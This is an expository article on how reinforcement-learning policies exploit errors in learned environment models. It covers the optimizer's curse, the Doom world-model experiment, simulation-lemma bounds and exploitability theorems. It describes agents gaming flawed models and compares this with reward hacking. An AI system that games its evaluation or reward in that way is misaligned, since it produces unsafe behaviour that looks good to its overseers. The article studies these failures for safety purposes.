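# How errors in learned environment models produce unsafe reinforcement learning policies

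## What a learned environment model is and how a policy comes to exploit it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Some agents also learn a model of their environment, which is a function fitted to recorded experience that predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. The agent can then plan or practise inside the model, where it can run many trials without breaking anything. But no such model is exactly right, and behaviour that looks good and safe inside it can fail or do harm in the real environment. Roboticists wrote about this problem in the 1990s, and it still occurs in the large robot models of 2026.

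### States, policies and models

A state describes the situation at one moment. For a walking robot, it includes the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of nearby obstacles. At each step the agent takes an action, which it picks using a rule called the policy. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Where failure has serious consequences, the designer may also count a separate safety cost for events such as collisions. Often the agent cannot observe the full state and has to infer it from camera images and other sensor readings, as Ibarz, Tan and colleagues explain in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of their own robotics work.

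Rewards usually count for less the later they come. A discount factor γ, a little below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the value of a policy π is

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E stands for the average over chance. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is then 100 steps, which is roughly how far ahead the agent's choices take account of consequences.

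An engineer who has accurate equations for how the state changes can use classical optimal control to find a good policy. Reinforcement learning is for cases where nobody has those equations. Model-free methods learn a policy directly from experience, while model-based methods first fit a dynamics model and then use it to optimise a policy. Ibarz and colleagues report that model-based methods typically need less real experience, which matters when every trial adds wear to a robot, and that a model fitted to large and varied data can serve many tasks.

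The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of a learned environment model. The model compresses the history of observations and actions into an internal state zₜ. Given zₜ and a candidate action aₜ, it outputs a probability distribution over the next internal state, the next observation, the reward, the safety cost and events such as the end of the episode. Some models predict only some of these, and some give a single best guess instead of a distribution. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a rollout, an imagined sequence of steps.

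Rollouts have two main uses. The first is planning at every step. The agent proposes many candidate action sequences, rolls each out in the model, scores the predicted results, carries out the start of the best sequence, and then plans again from the state it reaches. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) ran the cross-entropy method, a standard search procedure that repeatedly samples plans and resamples around the best of them, with 9,000 model rollouts for each decision.

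The other use is to train a policy on simulated experience, as the Dreamer family of agents does. The finished policy then acts without using the model. A planner that keeps observing the real state gets repeated chances to correct course, but training builds the model's errors into the policy's parameters. Wang and colleagues note that the policy can retain these errors even when the model is no longer used.

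### Where the errors come from

The most familiar source of error is too little data. A model fitted to a few hundred steps has to extrapolate to everything those steps did not cover. The gaps are seldom random, because factories and laboratories run their machines cautiously, so the records are dense around normal operation and empty around the conditions that lead to accidents. Uncertainty that comes from too little data is called epistemic, and it shrinks as more data is collected.

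Other errors do not shrink with more data, because the chosen type of model cannot represent the environment. For example, a linear model cannot fully capture the motion of a falling pole, and a model that outputs a single next state cannot represent a process that is partly random. Errors also persist when the designer leaves something out. Ibarz and colleagues traced most of the error in their simulators of legged robots to motor dynamics and to a delay that the simulators left out. Those simulators were largely hand-built, but a learned model that cannot represent delay would have the same problem.

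Hidden state causes errors that are easy to miss. If the next state depends on something the agent cannot see, two situations that look identical will turn out differently. Wang and colleagues describe a robot approaching an obstacle that has passed out of view. The internal state no longer represents the obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. They add that a summary of the past can be good enough to predict reward and still lack the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one.

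Finally, the environment may change after data collection ends. Tyres wear, loads get heavier, or someone waxes the floor. A model that was accurate in March is then wrong in June, and more data from March will not correct it.

Deliberate poisoning of a model is a different problem from ordinary gaps in the data, because an attacker can adapt to the defences.

### How optimisation picks out the flattering errors

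Some errors in a learned model make the future look better than it is, and others make it look worse. These errors may cancel out for a fixed policy, but they do not for a policy chosen because it scores well in the model.

Suppose a robot can take a safe route with a reward of 8 or a shortcut that gives a reward of 10 if the robot gets across and −50 if it falls. The robot falls on 20% of attempts, so the shortcut's expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2. If the training data contains five attempts at the shortcut, the chance that none of them includes a fall is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. In that case, a model that fits the recorded frequencies assigns falling a probability of zero and values the shortcut at 10, so the planner chooses it over the safe route.

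So with one shortcut, the planner goes wrong about a third of the time. Suppose instead there are 20 shortcuts, each with the same true risk and five recorded crossings. The chance that at least one has no recorded failures is 1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)²⁰, or about 99.96%. The planner then picks a shortcut with no recorded failures, predicts 10, and gets −2 on average.

The model in this example is not optimistic on average. If the recorded fall rate is p, its estimate for a shortcut is 10 − 60p. Since p averages 0.2, the estimate averages −2, which is exactly right. Some shortcuts happen to have two recorded falls in five, so its estimate for them is −14, which is far too low. Those errors do no damage because the planner avoids those shortcuts. All the harm comes from the planner comparing the estimates and picking the highest, which tend to be too high.

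More data helps, but slowly. The shortcut would beat the safe route only if the robot fell less than once in 30 crossings, and five crossings are too few to distinguish a rate of one in 30 from one in five. Even with 20 recorded crossings of each shortcut, 400 in all, there is about a 21% chance that at least one shortcut has no recorded fall.

The same reasoning holds whenever the model's estimate of each policy's value is the true value plus an error that averages zero. The planner chooses the policy with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best policy. On average, the best policy's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen policy's true value. The chosen policy's estimate is therefore, on average, no lower than its true value, and it is strictly higher if the errors ever change the choice. Underestimating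 a good policy can lead the planner to reject it. The agent then forgoes some reward, and the mistake goes undetected because the policy is never tried in the real environment.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an illustration by James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) in which three options are all truly worth zero and their estimates are independent and unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. This average rises to about 1.5 with 10 options and about 3.2 with 1,000. Neighbouring plans in a learned model share many of the same errors, so the overestimate grows more slowly than it would with independent estimates, but it can still be large when a planner evaluates thousands of plans per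 decision.

Differences in the size of errors also matter. If two groups of options have the same true values, but the data covers one group well and the other hardly at all, the estimates for the poorly covered group will scatter more widely, so the highest estimate overall will usually come from that group. Optimisation therefore draws a policy away from the data and towards the situations where the model is least reliable. Sommer and Schilling guard against this in their own planner by keeping every action within a set number of standard deviations of the demonstrated ones, so that rollouts stay in the region the model's data covers.

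Many robot models learn mainly from demonstrations in which the robot succeeds, much like the dataset of five crossings without a fall. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how such models judge failures. They took successful action sequences from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and altered them, for instance by releasing an object too early. They ran the altered sequences to see which failed, then tested models on the failures. On 484 verified failures from one group of tasks, a released model gave about 79% a predicted value on the success side of the scale. Its values distinguished failing actions from successful ones no better than chance. On a physical arm moving a cup, a video model fine-tuned only on successes produced a success-like future for 27 of 30 failing sequences.

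On another group of LIBERO tasks, the same model erred in the opposite direction, assigning low values to nearly every sequence, including 99.7% of those that succeeded. Across the task groups, it could not tell good actions from bad ones. Xu and colleagues tested the model's predictions but did not optimise a policy against them, so their results show errors that a planner could exploit, but not how much damage it would do.

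*GroundedDream* (2026) evaluated stronger and weaker versions of a robot policy in a simulator and in several world models. Two of the world models consistently overestimated success, most of all for the weaker versions. Bad policies therefore looked nearly as good as good ones, making it harder to use those models to choose between them.

### From "model bias" to "model exploitation"

*Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) gives an early and clear account of the problem. It considers a production line that runs conservatively, whose managers want it to respond faster but cannot risk a disaster while it learns. The simplest approach treats the learned model as correct and optimises against it, which, Schneider wrote, "may lead to disaster if the model is inaccurate".

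Schneider showed this on a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top, where the task was to move the cart quickly to a target without dropping the pole. A simple linear controller, fitted to 20 data points, succeeded from 10 units away but crashed from further out. Schneider used that controller to collect 50 data points, fitted a more flexible nonlinear model to them, and computed the best policy on the assumption that the model was exact. The new policy was safe from 12 units and crashed beyond that. The better model helped so little because the path it predicted to be best took the pole through angles and speeds far from any in the data.

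A cautious version, using the same 50 points, treated the next state as uncertain wherever data was sparse and averaged over the possibilities. Dropping the pole carried a penalty of a million, so paths through states with little data now had a high expected cost. This version started 17 units out and never dropped the pole. Over three rounds, each adding the data from the last run, its cost fell from 12,393 to 7,114 and then to 6,270 as it became less cautious.

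Atkeson reported a similar result in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1997). Planners that obeyed the learned model exactly often struggled to find reasonable plans early in learning. Planners that could depart from the model somewhat to lower the cost often did better.

In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) used the term "model bias" for the assumption behind Schneider's crashes, that the learned model resembles the real environment accurately enough. They credited the observation to Schneider and other roboticists of the 1990s. They illustrated the problem with several curves drawn through a handful of data points. All the curves fit the points but disagree wildly between and beyond them. A method that keeps only one curve makes essentially arbitrary predictions away from the data, yet these "are claimed with full confidence". PILCO keeps the whole spread of curves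 and accounts for the uncertainty when planning. It learned to swing up and balance a pendulum on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience.

"Model bias" now mostly means the systematic difference between what a model predicts and what the environment does. The optimiser's part in the failure is now usually called model exploitation. Ibarz and colleagues define it as occurring when a model is imperfect in some states and the search over actions finds the places where the model is "erroneously optimistic". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the term to two works from 2018 and 2019, the earlier of which contains a vivid demonstration of it.

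### The Doom experiment

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, asked whether an agent could learn to play a video game entirely inside its own model of the game. They used a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player can only step left, step right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

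Training began with 10,000 recorded games in which the player moved at random. One neural network, with about 4.4 million parameters, learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second, with about 1.7 million, learned to use the current 64 numbers, the action and its memory of the game so far to predict the next 64 numbers and the probability that the player had just died. The controller, which chose the moves, was a linear function with only 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm tested populations of controllers inside the model and repeatedly adjusted them towards the ones that survived longest. The best controller then played the real game, in which it had never trained.

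The predictive network did not output a single next frame. It gave a mixture of five bell curves over possible next frames, and the simulation drew one at random. A setting called the temperature, written τ, controlled how adventurous the draw was. At low temperature the simulation nearly always followed the likeliest course, and at high temperature less likely outcomes came up more often. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of the work, say that they adjusted the temperature specifically to stop the agent from exploiting the model's flaws. They trained controllers at five temperatures and compared the scores, given here as averages with standard deviations:

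| Temperature τ | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best previous entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored close to perfect inside the model but slightly worse than random moves in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model, and its real score was well above the threshold for solving the task.

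One of the two problems at low temperatures was that the simulated monsters never fired at τ = 0.1, whatever the player did. Firing was a less likely outcome in the model's predictions, and the simulation almost always picked the most likely one. Every policy therefore got a near-perfect score, so there was nothing to learn. As with the spotless shortcut, the model left out a real danger.

The other failure occurred only when the controller was optimised against the model. In early experiments, some controllers found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing, and when a fireball did begin to form, they moved so that it went out. Neither works in the real game. The random games had contained no such movements, so the model's predictions for them were guesswork, and the evolutionary search selected controllers that benefited from those guesses. The controller could also read the predictive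 network's memory directly, which made the model easier to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state instead of the picture on the screen.

A more random model was harder to exploit because putting out a fireball takes a precise sequence of moves that steers the simulation into one particular wrong state. When the model samples each next frame with more randomness, the same moves lead to a different state each time, so a trick that works in one simulated game fails in the next. The search scored each controller on its average over 16 games, so a trick that worked only occasionally added little to the score. Dodging fireballs works across most of the variations, and it also works in the real game. The higher temperature also made the model produce less likely outcomes again, including monsters shooting.

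The drawback was that simulated fireballs flew more erratically than real ones, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulated game was so hard that the controller learned a duller strategy, which scored lower on average in the real game but varied much less. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding early deaths might prefer that controller to the one with the record score.

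The scores inside the model don't help in choosing the temperature. They fall steadily down the table while the real scores rise and then drop, and the highest model score coincides with the lowest real one. Only trials in the real game could show that 1.15 was the best of the five temperatures. Those trials are easy to run in Doom, but for a robot near people or a chemical plant, using a model was supposed to avoid them.

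The simulation ended a game only when the predicted probability of death in that frame passed 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than drawing deaths at random, and it evidently did no great harm in this game. But the rule treats a 20% chance of death as zero, so in a setting like the shortcut it would hide the danger even if the model had estimated the risk perfectly.

### Wrong consequences and wrong goals

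Model exploitation resembles reward hacking, a better-known failure in which an agent earns a high score by doing something its designer did not want. Reward hacking results from an error in the stated goal, but model exploitation can occur even when the goal is exactly what the designer intended, because the model mispredicts the consequences of the agent's actions.

The shortcut can illustrate both. Suppose the designer forgets the penalty of 50 for a fall, so the robot receives 10 for setting out on the shortcut even if it falls. A robot with a perfect model will take the shortcut, fall one time in five, and receive the full reward it predicted. This is reward hacking, and no amount of data about falls will change the robot's behaviour. In the original example, the reward included the penalty, but the robot took the shortcut because its model didn't predict any falls. Data from real crossings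 would soon reveal that the reward was far below the prediction.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true environment ranks them in the opposite order. The model in the shortcut example is exploitable because the shortcut scores 10 against the other policy's 8 in the model, but −2 against 8 in the true environment. Reward hacking has the same definition, except that it compares two reward functions instead of a model and the true environment. The paper also proves a formal connection between model exploitation and reward hacking.

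This difference helps an engineer find the fault. If the measured reward collapses when the policy is run outside the model, the model is the first thing to check. If the reward holds up but people are still unhappy with what the robot does, the fault is more likely in the reward. The distinction is less clear when the model also learns to predict the reward, as many robot models now do. If the model scores a missed grasp as a success, that is a prediction error, and carrying out the grasp would expose it. Until someone does, a planner that maximizes the score will behave just as it would under a badly written goal.

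## How far real performance can fall below what the model predicts

A model that is nearly right at every step can still badly mispredict a policy's performance, because the errors build up over many steps. The mathematical limit on the misprediction depends on the size of the one-step error and on the effective horizon. When the horizon is long, this limit still allows a policy's real value to fall short of its predicted value by more than half.

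### The error of a single step

Let T(s′|s,a) be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let T̂(s′|s,a) be the model's probability for the same event. The total variation distance between them is

δ(s,a) = ½ Σ |T(s′|s,a) − T̂(s′|s,a)|,

where the sum runs over all possible next states. It measures how much probability the model puts in the wrong place. Suppose the robot on the shortcut really falls 20% of the time and the model predicts no falls. The model then has 0.2 too much probability on getting across and 0.2 too little on falling, and half the total is 0.2. A distance of 0 means the prediction is exactly right. A distance of 1 means the model gives no probability to anything that can really happen.

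Written without brackets, δ is the largest of these distances over every state and every action, including actions that no sensible policy would take.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, while analysing an algorithm that explores an unknown environment. They worked out how small the error in each transition probability had to be for the model to predict any policy's return to within a chosen margin. Later researchers simplified the formula by restating the condition in terms of the whole next-state distribution. The derivation below follows the standard proof, which Lobel and Parr (2024) present in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* before improving on it.

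Assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the model's reward function is exactly right. The value of any state then lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). For a fixed policy, let V(s) be its real value from state s and V̂(s) its value in the model. Let P(s′|s) and P̂(s′|s) be the real and predicted probabilities of moving from s to s′ under that policy.

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The immediate reward is the same in both worlds, so it cancels:

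V(s) − V̂(s) = γ [Σ P(s′|s) V(s′) − Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)].

Subtracting and adding Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′) inside the bracket splits the gap into two parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The sum containing P − P̂ is the harm from mispredicting this one step. The model has moved at most δ of the probability from some states to others, and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1−γ), so this sum is at most δ/(1−γ). The other sum is an average of the gaps at the next state. If D is the largest gap in any state, that average is at most D. Putting these together,

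D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD, and therefore D ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

The bound on lost performance from transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). One factor of the horizon arises because a single wrong step can lose all the reward that would have followed, and the other because an error can occur at every step. Errors in a learned reward function add only ε_R/(1−γ) to the bound, where ε_R is the most by which the model misjudges any single reward.

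With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.90 out of a possible 10, which is a useful guarantee. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the bound 99 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

### The tight form

Part of that second figure comes from the method of proof. Lobel and Parr noticed that the standard argument counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%.

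A tighter bound comes from measuring how much the state distributions in the real environment and the model overlap. If the policy starts in the same state in both, the two distributions share at least 1−δ of their probability after one step and at least (1−δ)ᵗ after t steps. Expected rewards on the shared part are the same, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most 1 − (1−δ)ᵗ. The standard bound effectively uses tδ instead. At δ = 0.01 and step 200, tδ is 2, or 200% of the probability, while 1 − (1−δ)ᵗ is about 87%.

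Adding up the discounted differences gives

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) = γδ / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ))).

This is Lobel and Parr's theorem for a model whose rewards are exactly right. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.83 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, the standard formula gives 9,990, which is meaningless because a policy can earn at most 1,000, while the tight formula gives 909.

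This limit can't be tightened without more information about the environment, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on its feet and nothing after it falls, and it can't get up again. In reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but in the model it never falls. At γ = 0.99, the model predicts a value of 100, while the real value is about 50. As Lobel and Parr put it, the transition error in effect changes the discount factor, because each step carries an extra chance that the rewards end.

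Many robot tasks stop after a fixed number of steps and don't discount rewards. Lobel and Parr give both bounds for that case too. Over 100 steps with δ = 0.01, the standard bound allows a gap of 49.5 and the tight bound allows 36.6, out of a possible 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better analysis of this gap won't help much, and that improvement has to come from the model's training objective.

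### When the planner picks the policy

The bound holds for all policies at once, so it also holds for the one a planner picks after searching through thousands. The optimizer's curse can't make that policy fall short of its predicted performance by more than the bound. This guarantee requires δ to cover every state and action, because the planner can select a policy that relies on any part of the model that δ leaves out.

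The model may overestimate the value of the policy the planner chooses and also underestimate the value of a better one. Each estimate can be off by as much as the bound, so the chosen policy's real value can fall short of the best policy's by up to twice the bound. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that is 99.5 out of a maximum of 100.

The real loss can exceed the single bound. Suppose the walking robot has two gaits. It never falls with gait A and falls on 2% of steps with gait B, but the model predicts 1% for both. Each prediction is off by 0.01. The model gives both gaits a value of about 50, so the planner has to break a tie. If it picks B, the robot earns about 34 instead of the 100 it could have earned with A.

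### Reversed rankings

A planner can choose the best policy using inaccurate value estimates, as long as they rank the policies correctly. For example, a model that underestimates every policy's value by 30 still leads the planner to the best one. This is why *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitability by reversed rankings rather than by errors in value.

A model or environment is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and a model is equivalent to the environment if both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's main theorem is that a reversal exists whenever the model and environment are not equivalent, neither is trivial, and the set of available policies contains an open subset.

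A policy here is a table of action probabilities, with one row for each state. A set of policies contains an open subset if it includes at least one policy whose probabilities can all shift slightly, in any combination, without the policy leaving the set. The set of all policies has this property, as do the set of policies within some margin of the best and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Excluding bad or erratic policies doesn't remove the reversals.

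The proof uses small changes to a policy. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it changes smoothly with them. If the real and predicted values rise fastest in different directions at some policy, then some small change to that policy raises the real value and lowers the predicted one. Ranking the policies before and after the change by real value therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by predicted value. If the directions instead agree throughout a region of policies, the properties of polynomial ratios imply that they agree for all policies, and the model is equivalent.

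Suppose a policy has two settings. Increasing the first raises both the real and the predicted value by 1 per unit. Increasing the second has no real effect, but the model predicts a gain of 0.1 per unit. If the first setting is raised by 0.05 and the second is lowered by 1, the real value rises by 0.05 while the predicted value falls by 0.05, which is a reversal with no practical importance.

The theorem shows that imperfect models nearly always misrank some policies, but it leaves open whether those errors are important, which the paper lists as a limitation. For example, if all the policies are within 0.1 of the best real value, picking the wrong one loses at most 0.1. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover a policy network with too few parameters to make every small change to the policy separately, though the model still misranks some of that network's policies if any adjustment of the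 parameters moves the predicted and real values in opposite directions.

A further reason for caution is that a reversal counts even if no training process would ever come across it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) make this point about reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, whose definition the model-exploitation paper adapts. A robot's dishwashing reward presumably ranks solving climate change below washing the dishes, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

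An engineer usually needs to compare only two policies, the new one and the one already running. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the Skalse definition to such a pair, made up of a reference policy and a policy that is optimal under the current proxy reward. It proves that the proxy doesn't reverse the pair's ranking under the true reward.

### Why a finite set of policies doesn't settle it

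A set with only finitely many policies has no room in it, so the theorem doesn't apply. For reward hacking, there is good news here. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function and any finite set of policies, some other reward function is safe to optimise in its place without being trivial or equivalent to it. (The 2026 paper adds a missing condition, which excludes some degenerate sets.)

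In their cleaning robot example, the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 each. A substitute reward that counts only the attic and bedroom can turn a preference into a tie but never reverses one. A reward that counts only the attic does reverse a preference, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

To prove that a safe substitute for the true reward function exists, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true function towards one that reverses some of its preferences. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so at the first tie the reward function has lost a distinction without reversing any. The proof also needs a path on which the reward function never becomes trivial.

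That argument doesn't work for transition models. A policy's value changes in proportion to the reward but depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way. Rewards can also take any value, so every reward function has an exact opposite. Transition probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the model with the opposite ranking that the argument requires may not exist.

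*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example in which the guarantee fails. The example has two states, each with one action that earns 1 and another that earns nothing, and three policies. The first policy always picks the rewarded action, the second picks it in only one state, and the third never picks it. The policies rank in that order whatever the transition probabilities are, so all models are equivalent and no safe, non-equivalent model exists.

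Nothing in that example can be exploited, because even a very inaccurate model ranks the policies correctly. The example only rules out a general guarantee that an imperfect but harmless model exists. The paper leaves open which finite sets of policies allow such a model.

The same paper proves that if a model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse it in the true environment. In the shortcut example, a model without falls and a reward without the penalty lead to the same choice. The converse doesn't hold. If the reward depends only on the agent's action, and each policy always takes one fixed action, a wrong reward can reverse the ranking but a wrong transition model can't, because where the agent ends up doesn't affect the reward.

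### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals are nearly unavoidable and mostly harmless, the paper also defines a version with a threshold ε. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies such that one has an expected return more than ε higher in the environment, while the other has an expected return more than ε higher in the model.

The tight simulation lemma limits when this can happen. Call its bound B. If the environment and the model each have a margin above ε in opposite directions, the two margins add up to more than 2ε. But that total is also the error in one policy's value plus the error in the other's, and each is at most B. So a reversal of this size requires B to be greater than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives

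H(ε,δ) = ½ [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

As long as 1/(1−γ) is at most H, no policy can beat another by more than ε in the model and lose to it by more than ε in the real environment. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps.

At ten control steps per second, eleven steps is only about one second of walking. Extending the horizon to 100 steps with the same tolerance ε would require a model error δ of about 0.0001, or about 0.001 if the tolerance grows in proportion to the largest possible value. The paper also gives a rougher rule, that the horizon should stay below √(ε/δ), so doubling the horizon at a fixed tolerance takes a model about four times as accurate.

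A horizon counts as unsafe only if the model's preference and the real loss both exceed ε, so a safe horizon still allows a real loss greater than ε when the model is nearly indifferent. With an effective horizon of 11, for example, the model values both gaits at 10, but gait A really earns 11 and gait B about 9.2. The planner can choose gait B and lose about 1.8, even though the horizon is safe for ε = 1. In general, following the model's ranking within the safe horizon loses at most 2ε.

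Shortening the horizon also has a drawback, because an agent with an effective horizon of 11 steps gives little weight to a crash 50 steps away. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that planning with a shorter horizon than the true one can still produce a better policy when the model comes from limited data. The number of steps a planner simulates is a separate setting with a similar trade-off. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best number was between 6 and 14 on all four tasks tested.

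The paper makes only one comparison to show how loose these guarantees are in practice. It uses four pairs of transition models in a three-state environment with γ = 0.9, where the largest possible value is 10. The last column gives the smallest ε for which the theorem rules out a reversal.

| Relationship between the two models | δ | Largest actual reversal | Guarantee from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
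| One model is trivial | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Same ranking | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

These models are very inaccurate and the environment is tiny, so we can infer little about robots from the numbers. But δ is a poor predictor of harm, since the pair with δ = 0.81 produced a much smaller reversal than the pair with δ = 0.64.

### Why nobody knows δ

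The bounds hold for any δ, but δ is hard to measure. Suppose an engineer wants to check one action in one state for an outcome that the model leaves out. If the outcome occurs 1% of the time, the engineer needs about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Because δ is a maximum over all states and actions, the engineer would have to repeat this for every action in every state, including dangerous ones such as driving at the wall.

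Kearns and Singh built this kind of check into their algorithm, which treats a state as known only after trying every action there often enough to trust the estimates. In their analysis, the required number of tries grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by 16. This was a theoretical advance because it showed that the amount of data needed doesn't grow exponentially. But the method doesn't help a robot that sees through a camera, because it never gets exactly the same image twice. For states and actions that the data doesn't cover at all, δ can't be bounded from the data without further assumptions, such as that similar states behave similarly. Guarantees for learning on a real system depend on such assumptions.

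One solution is to replace the maximum error with an average. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) proves a version of the lemma that averages the model's error over a distribution of states. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, use a version that weights the error by how often a policy visits each state and action, so errors where the policy never goes don't count.

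The relevant average error is over the new policy's visits in the real environment, but the data usually comes from an older policy. Suppose the old policy spent one step in 1,000 in a region where the model assigns half the probability to the wrong outcomes. That region adds only 0.0005 to the average error on the old data. If the new policy spends a fifth of its time there, the region adds 0.1. Optimisation tends to draw a policy into such regions, as in the shortcut example. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a 2019 method, has its own bounds for short rollouts that start from real states, which include a term for this change of policy.

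Even with the right weighting, total variation treats all misplaced probability alike. Vemula and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision problem in which only the choice at one state, A, matters, because a wrong move there leads to a heavily penalized state. A model that is wrong only at A has a lower prediction error than a model that is wrong everywhere except A, but only the first model leads to the bad decision.

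The exploitability and safe-horizon theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, and the paper leaves continuous ones to future work. Total variation is awkward in continuous spaces because it can fail to reflect the size of an error. If a model predicts that a gripper will stop at exactly 100 millimetres and it stops at 101, the predicted and actual distributions don't overlap, so the distance is 1, the same as for a much larger error.

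*On Training in Imagination* (2026) avoids this by measuring how far the predicted state is from the real one. It assumes deterministic dynamics and limits on how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change when their inputs change slightly. Its bound requires γL_f(1+L_π) to be less than 1, where L_f is the most that one step of the true dynamics can magnify a small difference, and L_π is the corresponding figure for the policy. If a falling pole magnifies small differences by 5% per step, the condition fails at γ = 0.99, even for a policy that ignores the state. A good controller corrects such differences in practice, but the formula includes only how much the policy might make them worse.

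### Safety costs and rare disasters

By the same algebra, if each step has a safety cost between 0 and 1, a policy's real expected cost can exceed its predicted cost by at most the tight bound. To guarantee that the policy stays within a budget, an engineer would have to require its predicted cost to be below the budget minus the bound. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 50, so the engineer could not guarantee a budget of 5 even for a policy with a predicted cost of zero.

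The bound is also proportional to the gap between the smallest and largest possible cost of a step, so it guarantees less about the average cost when the worst possible cost is higher. A penalty of a million, like the one Schneider set for dropping the pole, raises the bound at γ = 0.9 from 0.83 to roughly 830,000.

An average can also hide rare, severe accidents. A robot that scrapes a table leg on every step, with a penalty of 0.001 each time, has the same expected penalty per step as one that otherwise moves perfectly but has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of an accident with a penalty of 1. Discounting worsens the problem, because at γ = 0.99 an accident at step 300 counts for only 5% of its penalty.

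A designer can get around some of this by tracking disasters separately, with an undiscounted cost of 1 if one happens during the task and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of a disaster. But the model's errors are still far too large for this purpose, because total variation limits the absolute error in a probability, and for rare events the relative error matters. A model with δ = 0.01 can give a disaster a probability of zero at every step when the true figure is 1%. Over 100 steps, the real probability of a disaster can then reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

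To be sure that the real probability of a disaster over 100 steps is no more than one in 1,000 above the predicted one, δ would have to be about 0.00001. Checking that for a single action in a single state would take about 300,000 tries without a disaster.

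## Measuring where the model is wrong

An engineer can use small tests to find out where a model is wrong and whether its mistakes affect decisions, but can't measure its largest error over every state and action. The easiest tests use recorded data, while more informative ones need new trials in the real environment or in a simulator that the engineer trusts more than the learned model.

### One-step error on held-out data

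Before training, the engineer sets aside some recorded episodes. The trained model then predicts each next state in those episodes from the current state and action. The usual score is the average squared error between the predicted and recorded states. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded next state.

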